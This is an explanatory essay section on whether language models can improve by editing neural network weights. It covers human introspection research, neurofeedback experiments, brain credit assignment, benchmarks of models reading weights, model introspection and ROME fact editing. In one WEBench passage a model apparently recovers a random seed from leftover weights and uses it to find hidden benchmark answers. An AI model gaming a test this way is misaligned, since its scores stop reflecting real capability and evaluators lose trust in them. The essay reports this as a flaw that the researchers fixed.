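Learning French changes the strengths of many synapses, the connections through which one nerve cell influences another. The learner never sees these changes or decides where to make them. Skeptics of self-editing can argue from this that reading one's synapses is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning. People already learn without doing so, and a learner given a complete list of their roughly hundred trillion synapses still wouldn't know which ones to change to speak French. On this view, a model that reads its own weights is no better off than the learner with the list.

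The first lesson is true but proves little, because people also managed without microscopes for a long time, and microscopes were still useful. The second is a thought experiment that nobody can run, since no instrument can measure every synapse in a living brain. It is plausible because, as the previous section explained, knowing a connection's strength doesn't tell you what changing it would do.

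The chatbot Claude makes a version of this argument in *Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea*. It points out that neurons have no access to the circuit diagram of their own tissue, and that the brain improves by adjusting its connections through experience. People became more capable by inventing writing, arithmetic and computers, which did not change the brain's basic design.

Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson from the same fact. Human discoveries have made further discoveries easier, but the brain that makes them is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago because nobody has been able to rewrite it. He thinks an AI need not have this limit.

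Fan and colleagues observe that a person has no separate training run, because the brain that does the work also changes with each success and failure. They want models to learn this way too. But people don't choose how their brains change, so the comparison supports letting models learn continuously more than it supports having them choose their own weight changes by reasoning.

### Reports of one's own reasons

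Psychologists have tested how well people can observe their own minds, but at the level of reasons and choices rather than synapses. In the best-known negative assessment, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When asked why they did something, people name a plausible cause, and they are right only when it happens to be the real one.

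One of their main examples is an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked around the room, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they got the idea, they said things like "It just dawned on me". Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Maier also showed some people a useless hint before the helpful one, and all of them credited the useless hint and denied that the helpful one had played any part.

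Nisbett and Wilson added small studies of their own. In one, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. In another, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorizing the pairs raised the share of target answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers, and instead gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide".

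People can also fail to notice that they have changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell (1970) in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had written freely shifted towards the position in the essay, but when asked to recall what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as the old one. A comparison group remembered its earlier opinions without difficulty.

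Nisbett and Wilson admit that their sample of situations was not neutral, because they looked for cases where they expected people to be wrong. They add that their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports, which suggests that psychologists had no special insight either. A reply, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), called their review of earlier research selective and incomplete. It also argued that their data could have been affected by demand characteristics, which are cues that suggest to participants what they are supposed to say.

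The strongest recent evidence for introspection comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers compared these reports with estimates based on the choices themselves. The average correlation, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none, was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 when the choices were between real films.

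A participant could score well without introspection by remembering their choices and working out what they cared about. So the researchers showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. Observers averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, clearly below the participants themselves, who probably knew something that their choices alone did not reveal. The result also surprised specialists. Of 147 decision researchers who guessed the correlation for homes, only three guessed 0.80 or higher, and the average guess was 0.44.

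The task was easier than it sounds. About half of the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute and only had to name it, although the average was still high (0.75 and 0.82) without them. All the participants also knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose. They were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Only 35% to 47% identified the method correctly, against about 17% by chance. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* raises the possibility that some failures of introspection come from inattention. If so, people might report their mental processes more accurately after training in where to direct their attention.

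The two bodies of evidence fit together reasonably well. People can often report what they were deliberately weighing, and often miss influences they weren't attending to, such as the position of some stockings. But even the most accurate participant reported that kitchen quality had mattered, and knew nothing about which neurons had made it matter. Accurate reports at this level would not tell anyone which synapses to change. (Whether language models can report their own internal states is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

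### Learning with feedback from neurons

Several experiments have given animals more direct information about their own brain activity. In *Operant conditioning of cortical unit activity* (1969), Eberhard Fetz recorded single neurons in the part of monkeys' brains that controls movement. He gave a monkey a food pellet when the chosen neuron fired at a high rate, and he usually also gave it a sound or visual signal that tracked the neuron's firing. After several training sessions, the monkeys could raise the activity of newly selected neurons by 50 to 500 percent.

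The control could be quite specific. In *Operant control of precentral neurons* (1980), two monkeys received rewards for controlling one neuron while researchers monitored another on the opposite side of the brain. Across 38 complete experiments, both neurons changed their firing when the task began. But as the monkey brought the rewarded neuron under control, the monitored one showed no further significant change. The researchers monitored only one other neuron, so other parts of the brain may have changed.

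The monkeys in these experiments received a sound, a light or a pellet as feedback. Like the score described in the previous section, this feedback indicated how well the brain was doing but carried no information about individual weights, which here are the many synapses that make a neuron fire. An automatic learning process changed the synapses, so no monkey had to find them.

Brain-computer interfaces extend this to many neurons at once. Electrodes record the neurons' activity, and a program called a decoder translates it into movements of a cursor or robotic arm. Because the experimenters write the decoder, they know exactly how each recorded neuron affects the cursor or arm, which they couldn't know for a natural movement. They can also change the decoder and watch the animal relearn the task.

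The difficulty of relearning depends on which patterns of activity the brain already produces. Neurons' firing rates tend to rise and fall together in a limited number of combinations, which neuroscientists call the neural manifold. Suppose two neurons, a and b, always fire at the same rate. If the cursor moves according to a + b, the animal can control it by raising or lowering both rates. If the experimenter changes the rule to a − b, the cursor stays still because the difference is always zero. To move it, the animal has to produce a combination that its brain doesn't normally produce, and until it does, the feedback doesn't indicate which way to change.

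Sadtler and colleagues tested this with monkeys in 2014, in a study cited by *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*. The monkeys learned new decoders within a session if existing combinations of neural activity were enough to operate them, and mostly failed otherwise. The review *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* cites such experiments as evidence that the manifold determines which motor skills are easy to learn. Golub and colleagues (2018) later found that during quick relearning, monkeys kept much the same set of activity patterns but used them for different movements. Oby and colleagues (2019) found that new patterns appeared when monkeys practised for several days.

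These monkeys thus learned quickly largely by putting existing patterns to new uses. The helpful edits described in the previous section, where random changes or 13 adjustable numbers improved a trained language model, look loosely similar. In both cases, earlier learning had left only a small search to do.

Decoded neurofeedback shows the same separation between result and process in people. In a 2011 study by Shibata and colleagues, volunteers in a brain scanner tried to make a disc on a screen grow. They didn't know that its size depended on how closely the activity in their visual cortex matched the pattern for stripes at a particular angle. They learned to enlarge the disc, and afterwards they were better at recognizing stripes at that angle.

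### How the brain may assign credit

The brain has to turn a pellet or a growing disc into changes at the right synapses. Neuroscientists don't yet know how it does this, and they have long doubted that it could use backpropagation. In the two-weight network, the gradient for w1 included a factor of 2, the value of w2. A synapse early in a chain of neurons would likewise need the strengths of the synapses after it, and that information has no obvious way to reach it. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem. Backpropagation also runs forward and then backward, and nobody has found such a clean alternation in the brain.

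Portes, Schmid and Murray, in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, simulated two ways around the weight transport problem. One uses random variation. Each neuron's activity fluctuates a little, and when the outcome is better than expected, the connections change so as to make the recent fluctuations more likely to happen again. In simplified form, the rule is

change in a connection = step size × (reward − expected reward) × (fluctuation in the receiving neuron × activity of the sending neuron)

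The rule uses only information available at the connection, plus the reward, which can be a single number broadcast to the whole network. Like the random-direction estimates in the previous section, its changes follow the true gradient on average, but each one is very noisy.

The other way is to send error signals back through connections that only roughly match the forward ones. Suppose a cursor's position is 3a − b, and it is 1 unit too low. Exact credit assignment would change a and b in the proportion 3 to −1. With a step size of 0.05, a rises by 0.15 and b falls by 0.05, so the cursor moves up by 0.5. If the feedback connections carry the proportion 2 to 1 instead, a rises by 0.10 and b rises by 0.05. The change to b is in the wrong direction, but the cursor still moves up by 0.25. In simulations by Portes and colleagues, networks could learn whenever the feedback was partly aligned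 with the true mapping, and learned faster when the alignment was better.

With a single broadcast reward, every neuron should receive the same signal, whereas feedback connections should give each neuron its own, which researchers call a vectorized signal. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (2025), Francioni, Tang and colleagues looked for vectorized signals in mice. Six mice learned to rotate a striped image to a target angle using only their brain activity. The researchers had picked two intermingled groups of four or five neurons each. Activity in one group turned the image towards the target and activity in the other turned it away, so the researchers knew which way each neuron's activity ought to change.

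They then compared the activity in each neuron's cell body with that in its distant dendrites, the branches where feedback from other brain areas is thought to arrive. When the error was falling, the dendritic signals were relatively strong in the helpful neurons and relatively weak in the opposing ones. When the error was rising, the reverse was true. All six mice showed this pattern, whereas a broadcast signal would have affected both groups alike. When the researchers used light to activate inhibitory cells that suppress the dendrites, the pattern disappeared and the mice learned less well.

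This is good evidence for neuron-specific signals, though the signals were faint. From the dendritic activity, the researchers could tell rewarded trials from unrewarded ones with 63% accuracy and predict success before the outcome with 57% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Suppressing dendrites throughout the task might also have disturbed something other than learning. Francioni and colleagues leave open how much the signals instruct changes in synapses and how much they just take part in ongoing computation.

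Researchers disagree about whether any of this resembles backpropagation. Francioni and colleagues stress two differences. The dendritic signals followed how fast the error was changing rather than the error itself, and they seemed to arrive alongside the ordinary input, in a separate part of the cell, without a backward phase. Other researchers stress the similarities. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes a theory by Ziyin, Chuang and Poggio that the brain may perform gradient descent without explicitly computing a gradient. The theory relies on a well-documented process in which signals from other pathways change the strength of a synapse.

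Liao, Ziyin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cortical Motif for Learning with Vectorized Errors*, built a network along these lines. One stream of artificial neurons carries the input forward and another carries errors back, and all the connections within and between the streams start out random and adjust themselves by local rules. Under certain assumptions, they proved that each forward connection changes by approximately

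H × (the change that gradient descent would make)

leaving aside a term that shrinks all the weights slightly. H is a matrix that can stretch or turn the gradient descent step but never turns it by more than a right angle, so a small step doesn't increase the loss. The proof assumes that the connections between the streams change slowly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the network reached 51.9%, compared with 50.4% for ordinary gradient descent. When Liao and colleagues replaced the neuron-specific errors with one number per layer, learning became much worse.

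These scores are low for image recognition, and a working model doesn't show that the brain uses the same method. Approximating gradient descent is also a weaker claim than performing backpropagation, since many procedures produce changes that point roughly downhill. But if these theorists are even partly right, human learning would be a version of gradient descent that runs on local signals without help from conscious reasoning. The brain would then not be an example of a system that learns quickly by choosing its own connection changes.

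### What people do control

People still have a lot of influence over what they learn. Someone learning French can decide to practise the past tense because they keep getting it wrong, to learn common words before rare ones, or to stop memorizing lists and start talking to people. These decisions change the experiences the brain learns from, and the learning process then determines which synapses to adjust.

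The kind of self-knowledge that Morris, Carlson and colleagues found is useful for deciding what to practice. A learner who notices "I always hesitate before irregular verbs" can choose the next exercise without knowing anything about the neurons involved. Many effective psychological therapies are based on a similar assumption, that people can become aware of the thinking behind their bad decisions and then change it.

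Sometimes it is best to leave the process alone. Nisbett and Wilson quote the novelist Henry James, who dropped a promising idea into "the deep well of unconscious cerebration", hoping it would come back improved. The mathematician Henri Poincaré recalled that a solution came to him as he stepped onto a bus, when he had forgotten about his mathematics. Both men's earlier work had supplied the material, but neither could describe what happened to it afterwards.

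The closest counterpart in AI to human learning is a model that chooses its own training data and leaves the weight changes to gradient descent. A later section covers this approach. If human learning is a guide, it looks like a more natural form of self-improvement than a model editing its own weights. But people may learn this way only because they have no alternative.

### Where the analogy fails

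Nobody can read a brain the way a program reads a file of weights. Francioni and colleagues tracked calcium signals, an indirect measure of activity, in 466 neurons about 15 times a second, but they didn't measure the strength of any synapse. A model can look up the exact value of any of its billions of weights, and can run itself on an input while recording every intermediate result.

A model can also try a change and then discard it, whereas a person who practises a bad technique for a month can't go back to the brain they had before. In Fan and colleagues' sessions, the weights of the model doing the editing never changed. Its edits affected only the test runs it asked for, and it could leave no edit if it decided that none of them helped.

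Experiments on a model's learning can be much cleaner than experiments on a person's. Fan and colleagues had a model answer the same problems with and without an edit, using the same random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance element in its answers), which makes it easier to tell the edit's effect from luck. A student can't take the same exam twice from the same starting point, once with a month of extra lessons and once without. Researchers can also run many copies of a model in parallel, each with a different change, as evolution strategies do.

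The argument about French is therefore much weaker for a model. Exact access to the weights still doesn't show which ones to change, but it lets the model find out by experiment, which the French learner with a list of synapses could not do. Those experiments can take a lot of compute, as the previous section showed.

People can improve with practice even when they don't know why they make mistakes, because their built-in learning process keeps running. A model with frozen weights has no such process, so an editor that replaces gradient descent has to do the credit assignment that the brain does automatically.

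Maier's participants solved the problem and then explained incorrectly how they had done it. A model's edit could likewise work for reasons other than the one the model gives. Fan and colleagues' model, for example, repaired its damaged copy while identifying 19 undamaged matrices as damaged. The tests on new problems are therefore better evidence of whether an edit works than the model's explanation.

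Fan and colleagues compare that repair to an injured animal recovering and to a sick physician treating themself. But an injured animal has to recover using the brain that was injured, whereas the undamaged original model planned the repair and worked on a separate, damaged copy.

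## What language models can read from weights

How much a model can learn from a network's weights depends partly on how it inspects them. The simplest way is to paste the weights into a prompt as text and have the model interpret them without tools. In a Python session, the model can also write code to multiply, sort and compare the weights. If it can also run the network, it can record hidden states and see how the network responds to particular inputs, which gives it evidence beyond the weights themselves.

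Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected that the summary of these experiments by Takehi and colleagues moves from describing networks that GPT-6 Astra read as raw numbers to describing a language model that Astra repaired by writing Python programs. A reader could easily think that Astra repaired the language model just by looking at its weights.

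### Weights as text

Takehi and colleagues trained four small networks to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a grid. They gave Astra the weights of each network (17,253 for Breakout) and asked which game the network played. Astra named all four games without tools or a list of candidates. It also recognized whether each of three diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, drew circles, squares or triangles.

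These tasks were easier than they sound. The prompts labeled the inputs by role, such as "agent" or "moving objects", and each input belonged to one square of the grid. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of Python to turn the first layer into a picture. For each square, the code measures the overall size of the 32 weights that lead out of it. In Breakout, the agent's large weights form a horizontal line at the bottom, where the paddle moves. The dimensions in the code imply that this layer holds 16,000 of the network's 17,253 weights, so nearly all of them can be matched to squares on the board.

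The structure of the diffusion models also helped Astra. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that their output layer connects hidden units directly to pixels, so its weights already resemble pictures of the shapes. Astra still got a detail wrong by drawing outlines instead of the filled shapes that the models draw.

A much smaller model can do some of this too. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, gave the same prompts to a model running on a laptop, and it correctly named Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. Each answer took 46 to 65 minutes. The Pac-Man answer used 43,506 tokens of reasoning. By the rule of thumb from the first section, that is about 2 × 10^15 operations, enough to run the little game network tens of billions of times.

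Astra may be reading weights partly as images. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave it the raw color values of a picture as a long list of numbers, without the picture's width or height. Astra correctly guessed that it was a playing card, probably the jack of spades. It was right again when they changed the width from 100 pixels to 94. This evidence comes from only one card, but the ability to arrange a list of numbers into a picture would help with networks whose inputs form a grid.

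Kundu repeated the reading tests with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, and added the controls that the original lacked. Kundu fixed the grading rules in advance, gave Claude three to five attempts at most networks, and included ten untrained networks. A model that confidently names a task for an untrained network must be guessing. Claude correctly identified all ten as untrained.

For the game test, Kundu used networks that play Atari games from the 128 bytes of the console's memory, which have no visual layout. Claude identified the game in 14 of 20 attempts. It always recognized Pong and Freeway, recognized Breakout four times out of five, and never recognized Ms. Pac-Man. It correctly found the bytes with the largest weights, but it often relied on remembered maps of Atari memory to connect them with a game, and it had no map that fit Ms. Pac-Man.

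Other answers depended more on what Claude expected than on the weights. Kundu trained networks on four simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and added unused inputs and outputs so that all the networks had the same shape. By accident, that shape was the usual one for LunarLander, one of the four tasks, and Claude named LunarLander as the task in 26 of 28 attempts. Kundu then chose another shape, which accidentally matched an unrelated benchmark, and Claude named that benchmark in 21 of 28 attempts. In the other seven, Claude noticed from the weights that some inputs were unused, and it named the right task every time.

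### Weights analyzed with code

Larger networks have too many weights to print, so a model has to examine them with programs. Takehi and colleagues used three small language models trained on Python code, English, and Japanese in Roman letters. They removed the input and output layers, which left about 7.2 million weights and no indication of which character was which. Astra had to name the training language and find the copying heads. Each layer's attention is divided into parts called heads. A copying head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it a more likely prediction.

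A head's weights reveal a good deal about what it does. If x and y are the hidden states at two positions, the head's interest in y from position x depends on

xᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) y

where W_Q and W_K are two of the head's weight matrices. Anyone can multiply these matrices without running the model, and the product describes what kinds of tokens the head matches. A similar product describes what the head writes once it has found a match. Multiplying matrices from different layers shows whether one head uses the output of another, and a copying head typically depends on an earlier head that looks one token back.

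With this method, Astra found exactly the copying heads that Takehi and colleagues had measured by running the models. In Kundu's version, Claude named the measured copying head in all 15 runs, though it also named a few extra heads on two of the models. Claude never found the Python model's strongest head for looking one token back, because it assumed that such heads had to be in the first layer. Both models applied the method well, which is useful, but human researchers had already published it, as Maier notes, and neither model discovered a new way to understand a network.

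The training language was harder to identify. Astra named it correctly in all six attempts, though its stated confidence was only between 0.48 and 0.62. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, so it was right only in the five with the English model. It had measured a real difference between the models, since the Python one seemed to use 75 to 100 distinct characters and the others 26 to 38, but it argued that even the larger number fitted English.

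The last of these tests is closest to what a self-editing model would need, because it involves identifying what fine-tuning changed. The researchers made pairs of models with 270 million weights each, training one to answer correctly and the other to be sycophantic, or agree with whatever answer the user suggests. Astra failed in all four attempts to identify the sycophantic model from the weights alone. When it could also see which words each model attended to, it was right for all three pairs, though Maier notes that this would happen by chance one time in eight.

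Claude picked the sycophantic model from the weights alone in all six runs. It reasoned that a sycophant has to copy the suggested answer, so it looked for attention heads that copy labels such as A, B, C and D. But Kundu gave it the models' vocabulary and input layer, which Astra may not have had. The six runs also covered only three pairs of models, and Claude named the same head both times for each pair, so they are closer to three independent guesses than six.

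| What the model had to find | Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Game a network plays | 4 of 4 networks | 14 of 20 attempts |
| Shape a diffusion model draws | 3 of 3 networks | 9 of 15 attempts |
| Training language | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 15 attempts |
| Copying heads | exact in 3 of 3 models | measured head included in 15 of 15 runs |
| Sycophantic model, from weights only | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 runs |
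| Sycophantic model, with attention patterns | 3 of 3 pairs | 6 of 6 runs |

The networks in the two studies differed, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the two models, but it does suggest that mechanisms are easier to read than training history. Kundu also tested the attention heads where Claude had located the sycophancy, using 200 new prompts to check whether they attended much more to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model. The heads Claude had named from weights alone failed, while those it named after seeing attention patterns passed every time. The first set might still have helped with copying in some other way, but an editor would have had better evidence for changing the second set.

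*Computation, not weight access* (2026) goes further and questions whether reading the weights helps at all. It tested leading language models on simulated networks that make clinical predictions. Without tools, the models could read small networks but not larger ones. With a tool for calculations, they accurately audited networks of up to 38,401 weights, and they did just as well when they couldn't see the weights. They succeeded by running experiments on the networks, which well-designed scripts did about as well. This approach suits auditing because an auditor only needs to know what a network does, while an editor also needs to know which weights are responsible.

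### What weights settle and what depends on data

The largest test of these abilities is WEBench, which Ali Sharifi-Zarchi and Amir Bahmani introduced in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*. It has 210 tasks in which a model reads, checks, builds or changes small networks. Most tasks use several different networks, for a total of 1,461 scored instances. The model can write programs to analyze the weights and can run a network at most 50 times, but it can't train anything or fit its answer to a network's outputs.

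Astra passed 1,218 instances, or 83%. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani counted a miss as a failure only where they had shown that a permitted method could succeed. Counting another 149 misses where they had not shown this would lower the rate to 76%. The results depend heavily on what determines the right answer.

| What settles the answer | Passed | Scored | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 | 448 | 100% |
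| The weights and a statistical model stated in the task | 256 | 271 | 94% |
| Behavior on real data the model doesn't see | 514 | 742 | 69% |

The contrast is sharper on tasks that only require Astra to read a network. It passed all 60 instances that didn't depend on unseen data and 65 of the 126 that did.

One success involved a network of 23 units that runs in a loop without any input. Its four outputs eventually repeat, and Astra had to say after exactly how many steps. A permitted run covers 1,024 steps, far too few to reach the repeat. Astra worked out from the weights that the network contained counters, each of which restarts after a fixed number of steps.

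Two counters with periods of 4 and 6 that signal together once will do so again every 12 steps, the lowest common multiple. If one signals only on even steps and the other only on odd steps, they never signal together. In one of the networks, the periods were 152 and 428, so the counters coincided every 16,264 steps. Each coincidence moved a chain of four more counters, which divided the signal by 488, 234, 66 and 220. The last output therefore repeats after

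16,264 × 488 × 234 × 66 × 220 = 26,966,815,349,760 steps

Astra solved all 20 instances of this task by reading the weights, without ever running a network. No amount of ordinary testing would have found the answer.

But researchers had built these networks by hand, with a design that Astra could recover. Of the 243 failures, 241 involved trained weights. In one of these tasks, Astra had to rewrite the last layer of a classifier for 20 breeds of cats and dogs so that it predicted ten new classes, each combining two similar breeds. The original layer has a row of weights for each breed. It multiplies each row by a list of features found in the photograph, adds an offset, and chooses the breed with the highest total. Astra gave each new class roughly the average of its two breeds' rows, and failed on all ten networks.

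A small example shows how averaging went wrong. Suppose a photograph has the features (2, 0.5) and shows breed A, whose row of weights is (5, 0) and scores 10. Its look-alike, breed B, has the row (0, 4) and scores 2. Averaging the two rows gives their combined class the row (2.5, 2), which scores only 6. If two other breeds both have the row (3, 2), their combined class scores 7 and wins. Taking the larger weight in each position instead gives A and B the row (5, 4), which scores 12.

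Because the features in this layer can't be negative, the second rule's score is never lower than the higher of the two breeds' scores, ignoring the offsets. The rule works on eight of the ten networks. When Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani added a sentence saying that the features were never negative, Astra found the rule itself and also passed on eight. The information it needed had been available in its original attempts, but it chose a plausible rule and never checked it by running the new layer on an image.

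In another pair of tasks, Astra predicted the direction of an edit's effect more reliably than its size. Asked whether proposed edits would make a classifier better or worse at recognizing a breed, it got all ten answers right in each of 30 instances. Asked whether proposed repairs would bring a damaged classifier within eight percentage points of the healthy one, it got all ten right in only 2 of 40 attempts. On the hardest version of the repair task, 54% of its individual answers were correct, less than the 58% it would have scored by rejecting every repair.

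The comparison isn't controlled, because the networks and edits differed, and some of the successes may have relied on regularities in how the edits were made. The second task is also very hard, since the best permitted method found so far solves only 12 of the 40. Still, a self-editing model needs both kinds of judgment, because an edit in the right direction can be the wrong size, as the large gradient step in the first section showed.

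The split in WEBench follows from what learning means. If f is the function that a network with weights w computes, its loss on a task is

L(w) = average over examples (x, y) of loss(f(x; w), y)

The weights completely determine the network's function f, but not which examples the network will be given. The same network can be used for two tasks that would benefit from opposite changes to it. Gradient descent gets information about the task from training examples. A model that reads only weights has to rely on what it already knows about the inputs, such as photographs or mathematics problems, or on any traces of the training data that remain in the network.

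Such traces can reveal detailed statistics of the training data. In another task, Astra had to adapt a classifier to photographs with missing color values, without seeing any photographs. The network had 96 filters that each read 12 color values, and it had stored how much each filter's output varied during training. If a is a filter's list of weights and C is the table of how the color values vary together, the stored variance is aᵀCa. Astra could read both a and the variance from the file, so each filter gave it a linear equation in the entries of C. With 96 equations and 78 unknowns, it solved for C and used it to estimate the missing values. It passed 49 of 50 instances.

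A model can also score well at reading weights by using traces of how the file was made, rather than what the network learned. In early versions of a few tasks, training had left some of the initial random weights unchanged. Astra used these weights to work out the random number generator's seed on 15 instances, and on at least one it used the recovered generator to find the hidden answers. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani excluded these instances and rebuilt the tasks. On one rebuilt task, naming the shuffled outputs of a classifier, Astra's results fell from four passes out of five to none.

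Newer models do much better on problems that were hard for Astra. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani took one task from each of the ten kinds of operation and chose the three instances of each task on which Astra had done worst. Fifteen of these 30 instances depended on unseen photographs.

| Model | Pass rate on all 30 | Passed, of 15 with unseen photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 43% | 1 |
| Astra 6.2 | 97% | 14 |
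| Claude Fable 5.2 | 76% | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 60% | 4 |
| ChatGPT Sol 6.1 | 57% | 4 |

Three models with openly available weights passed 20% or less. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original Astra because these instances were chosen for its failures, some of which may have been bad luck. The original Astra passed 59% of all the scored instances of the same ten tasks. Even so, Astra 6.2 solved 16 of the 17 instances that the original had failed, so most of those failures came from poor methods and unchecked assumptions, which a better model can avoid. None of the trained networks had more than about 400,000 weights, and none was a large language model, so the results are little evidence of how well any of these models could read a network of its own size.

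### Does a model know itself better than others do?

In all these experiments, one model read another network. A self-editing model might have an advantage that they didn't measure, if it has special access to its own internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work, calls this idea the privileged access hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model can use internal information about itself that nobody could reliably recover from its behavior alone.

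An accurate self-description isn't enough to show that a model is introspecting. A model may say that it is a language model because it learned to say so in training, or notice that it is behaving oddly by reading its earlier answers. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey therefore sets stricter conditions: the report has to be accurate, the model has to recognize its state before putting it into words, and it can't infer the state just from its own output. He tests this with concept injection, in which the experimenter adds the pattern for a concept to a model's hidden states and asks whether the model notices. The test also needs trials with nothing added, to catch models that report an injected concept every time. Lindsey notes that models' reports about themselves are often inaccurate and sometimes invented.

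Experiments on self-prediction use the same kind of control as the human study of choices between homes, in which paid observers tried to match people's own reports. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment, published in 2025, in which Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations and trained a second model on records of the first one's behavior. The first model predicted its own behavior more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it used information the records didn't contain.

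Other comparisons found no such advantage. Song and colleagues had models judge whether sentences were grammatically acceptable, then compared these judgments with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models can judge their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. A model wrote a sentence and judged whether its temperature was high or low, and other models made the same judgment from the prompt and the sentence. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. The test is demanding in one respect, because a model can detect temperature only through its effects on the text.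 Temperature is a setting of the program that picks the words and isn't stored in the weights.

The best evidence that models have an advantage in explaining themselves comes from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). It fine-tuned models to answer questions about a target model's internals, including how replacing part of a hidden state or removing part of the input would change the output. The target model learned to answer these questions about itself better than other models did, even when the others were more capable. Predicting the effect of a changed hidden state is fairly close to predicting the effect of a weight edit, so this kind of self-knowledge could help a model edit itself.

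A model can sometimes read itself better than another model can read it, but *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) offers an ordinary explanation. A model already works with hidden states in its own format, whereas a different model first has to learn to translate them. The fine-tuning study fits this explanation, since models explained a target better the more similar they were to it. If this explanation is right, a copy of the model would have the same advantage, and a closely related model would have some of it.

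That would still help a model that edits a copy of itself. But in the experiments that found an advantage, the models learned to describe or predict themselves through fine-tuning, so the skill came from gradient descent, which self-editing is supposed to replace. The questions were also about hidden states and behavior, and a model that can report these may still be unable to identify the weights that produced them. When Fan and colleagues' 27-billion-weight model examined its own hidden states, it used code and recorded runs, as an outside researcher would.

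## Editing another network's weights without gradients

Researchers could rewrite single facts in a language model several years before one language model could edit another. Much of the work on editing facts builds on ROME, a method from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). With a small change to one matrix, ROME could make a model answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

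Meng and colleagues first looked for where the model stored the fact. They ran the model on a sentence about the tower, then again with noise added to the tower's name, so that the model no longer gave the right city. Then they restored the original hidden states one at a time, a procedure they called causal tracing. Restoring states in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, often brought the answer back. This suggested that the MLPs in those layers stored the fact. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Its first matrix sets the activity of several thousand units, and its second matrix turns that activity into a change to the hidden state.

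ROME treats the second matrix, W, as a lookup table. The units' activity when the model reads the name is the key, k, and Wk is what the matrix adds to the hidden state in response. To change the fact, ROME needs a new matrix W′ that turns k into a new value v while changing the response to other keys as little as possible. Linear algebra gives the answer in one step, where C summarizes how active the units are, separately and together, on ordinary text:

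W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Suppose there are two units and a single output, with weights (2, 1). The fact's key is (1, 1), which gives 3, and the new value should be 5. The table also holds the keys (3, 0) and (0, 1), whose outputs are 6 and 1. Adding 1 to each weight would give the fact's key the right value, but it would move the other outputs to 9 and 2. Because the first unit is usually much more active, the formula adds only 0.2 to the first weight and 1.8 to the second. The fact's key now gives 2.2 + 2.8 = 5, and the other outputs move to 6.6 and 2.8. The sum of the squared disturbances is 3.6, compared with 10 when each weight increases by 1.

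This step needs no gradient, but it needs v. Nobody can write v down directly from the fact, because it is a list of a thousand or more numbers that later layers have to turn into "Rome". ROME finds v by gradient descent, adjusting its entries until the model gives the new answer while leaving the weights unchanged. The hardest part of the credit assignment therefore still relies on backpropagation. MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2023) by Meng, Sharma and colleagues, spreads its changes over several layers and can write thousands of facts at once, but it also gets its target values from gradients.

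Hase, Bansal and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that locating a fact in a network doesn't show where to edit it, contrary to what the name "locate-and-edit" implies. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) uses that name for a group of methods that includes ROME and MEMIT. The 2023 study edited facts at different layers and compared each edit's success with the causal tracing results for the same fact. The two were almost unrelated, and edits could work well in layers where tracing had found little. This is a problem for self-editing, because a model could correctly find where something goes wrong and still not know where to make the edit.

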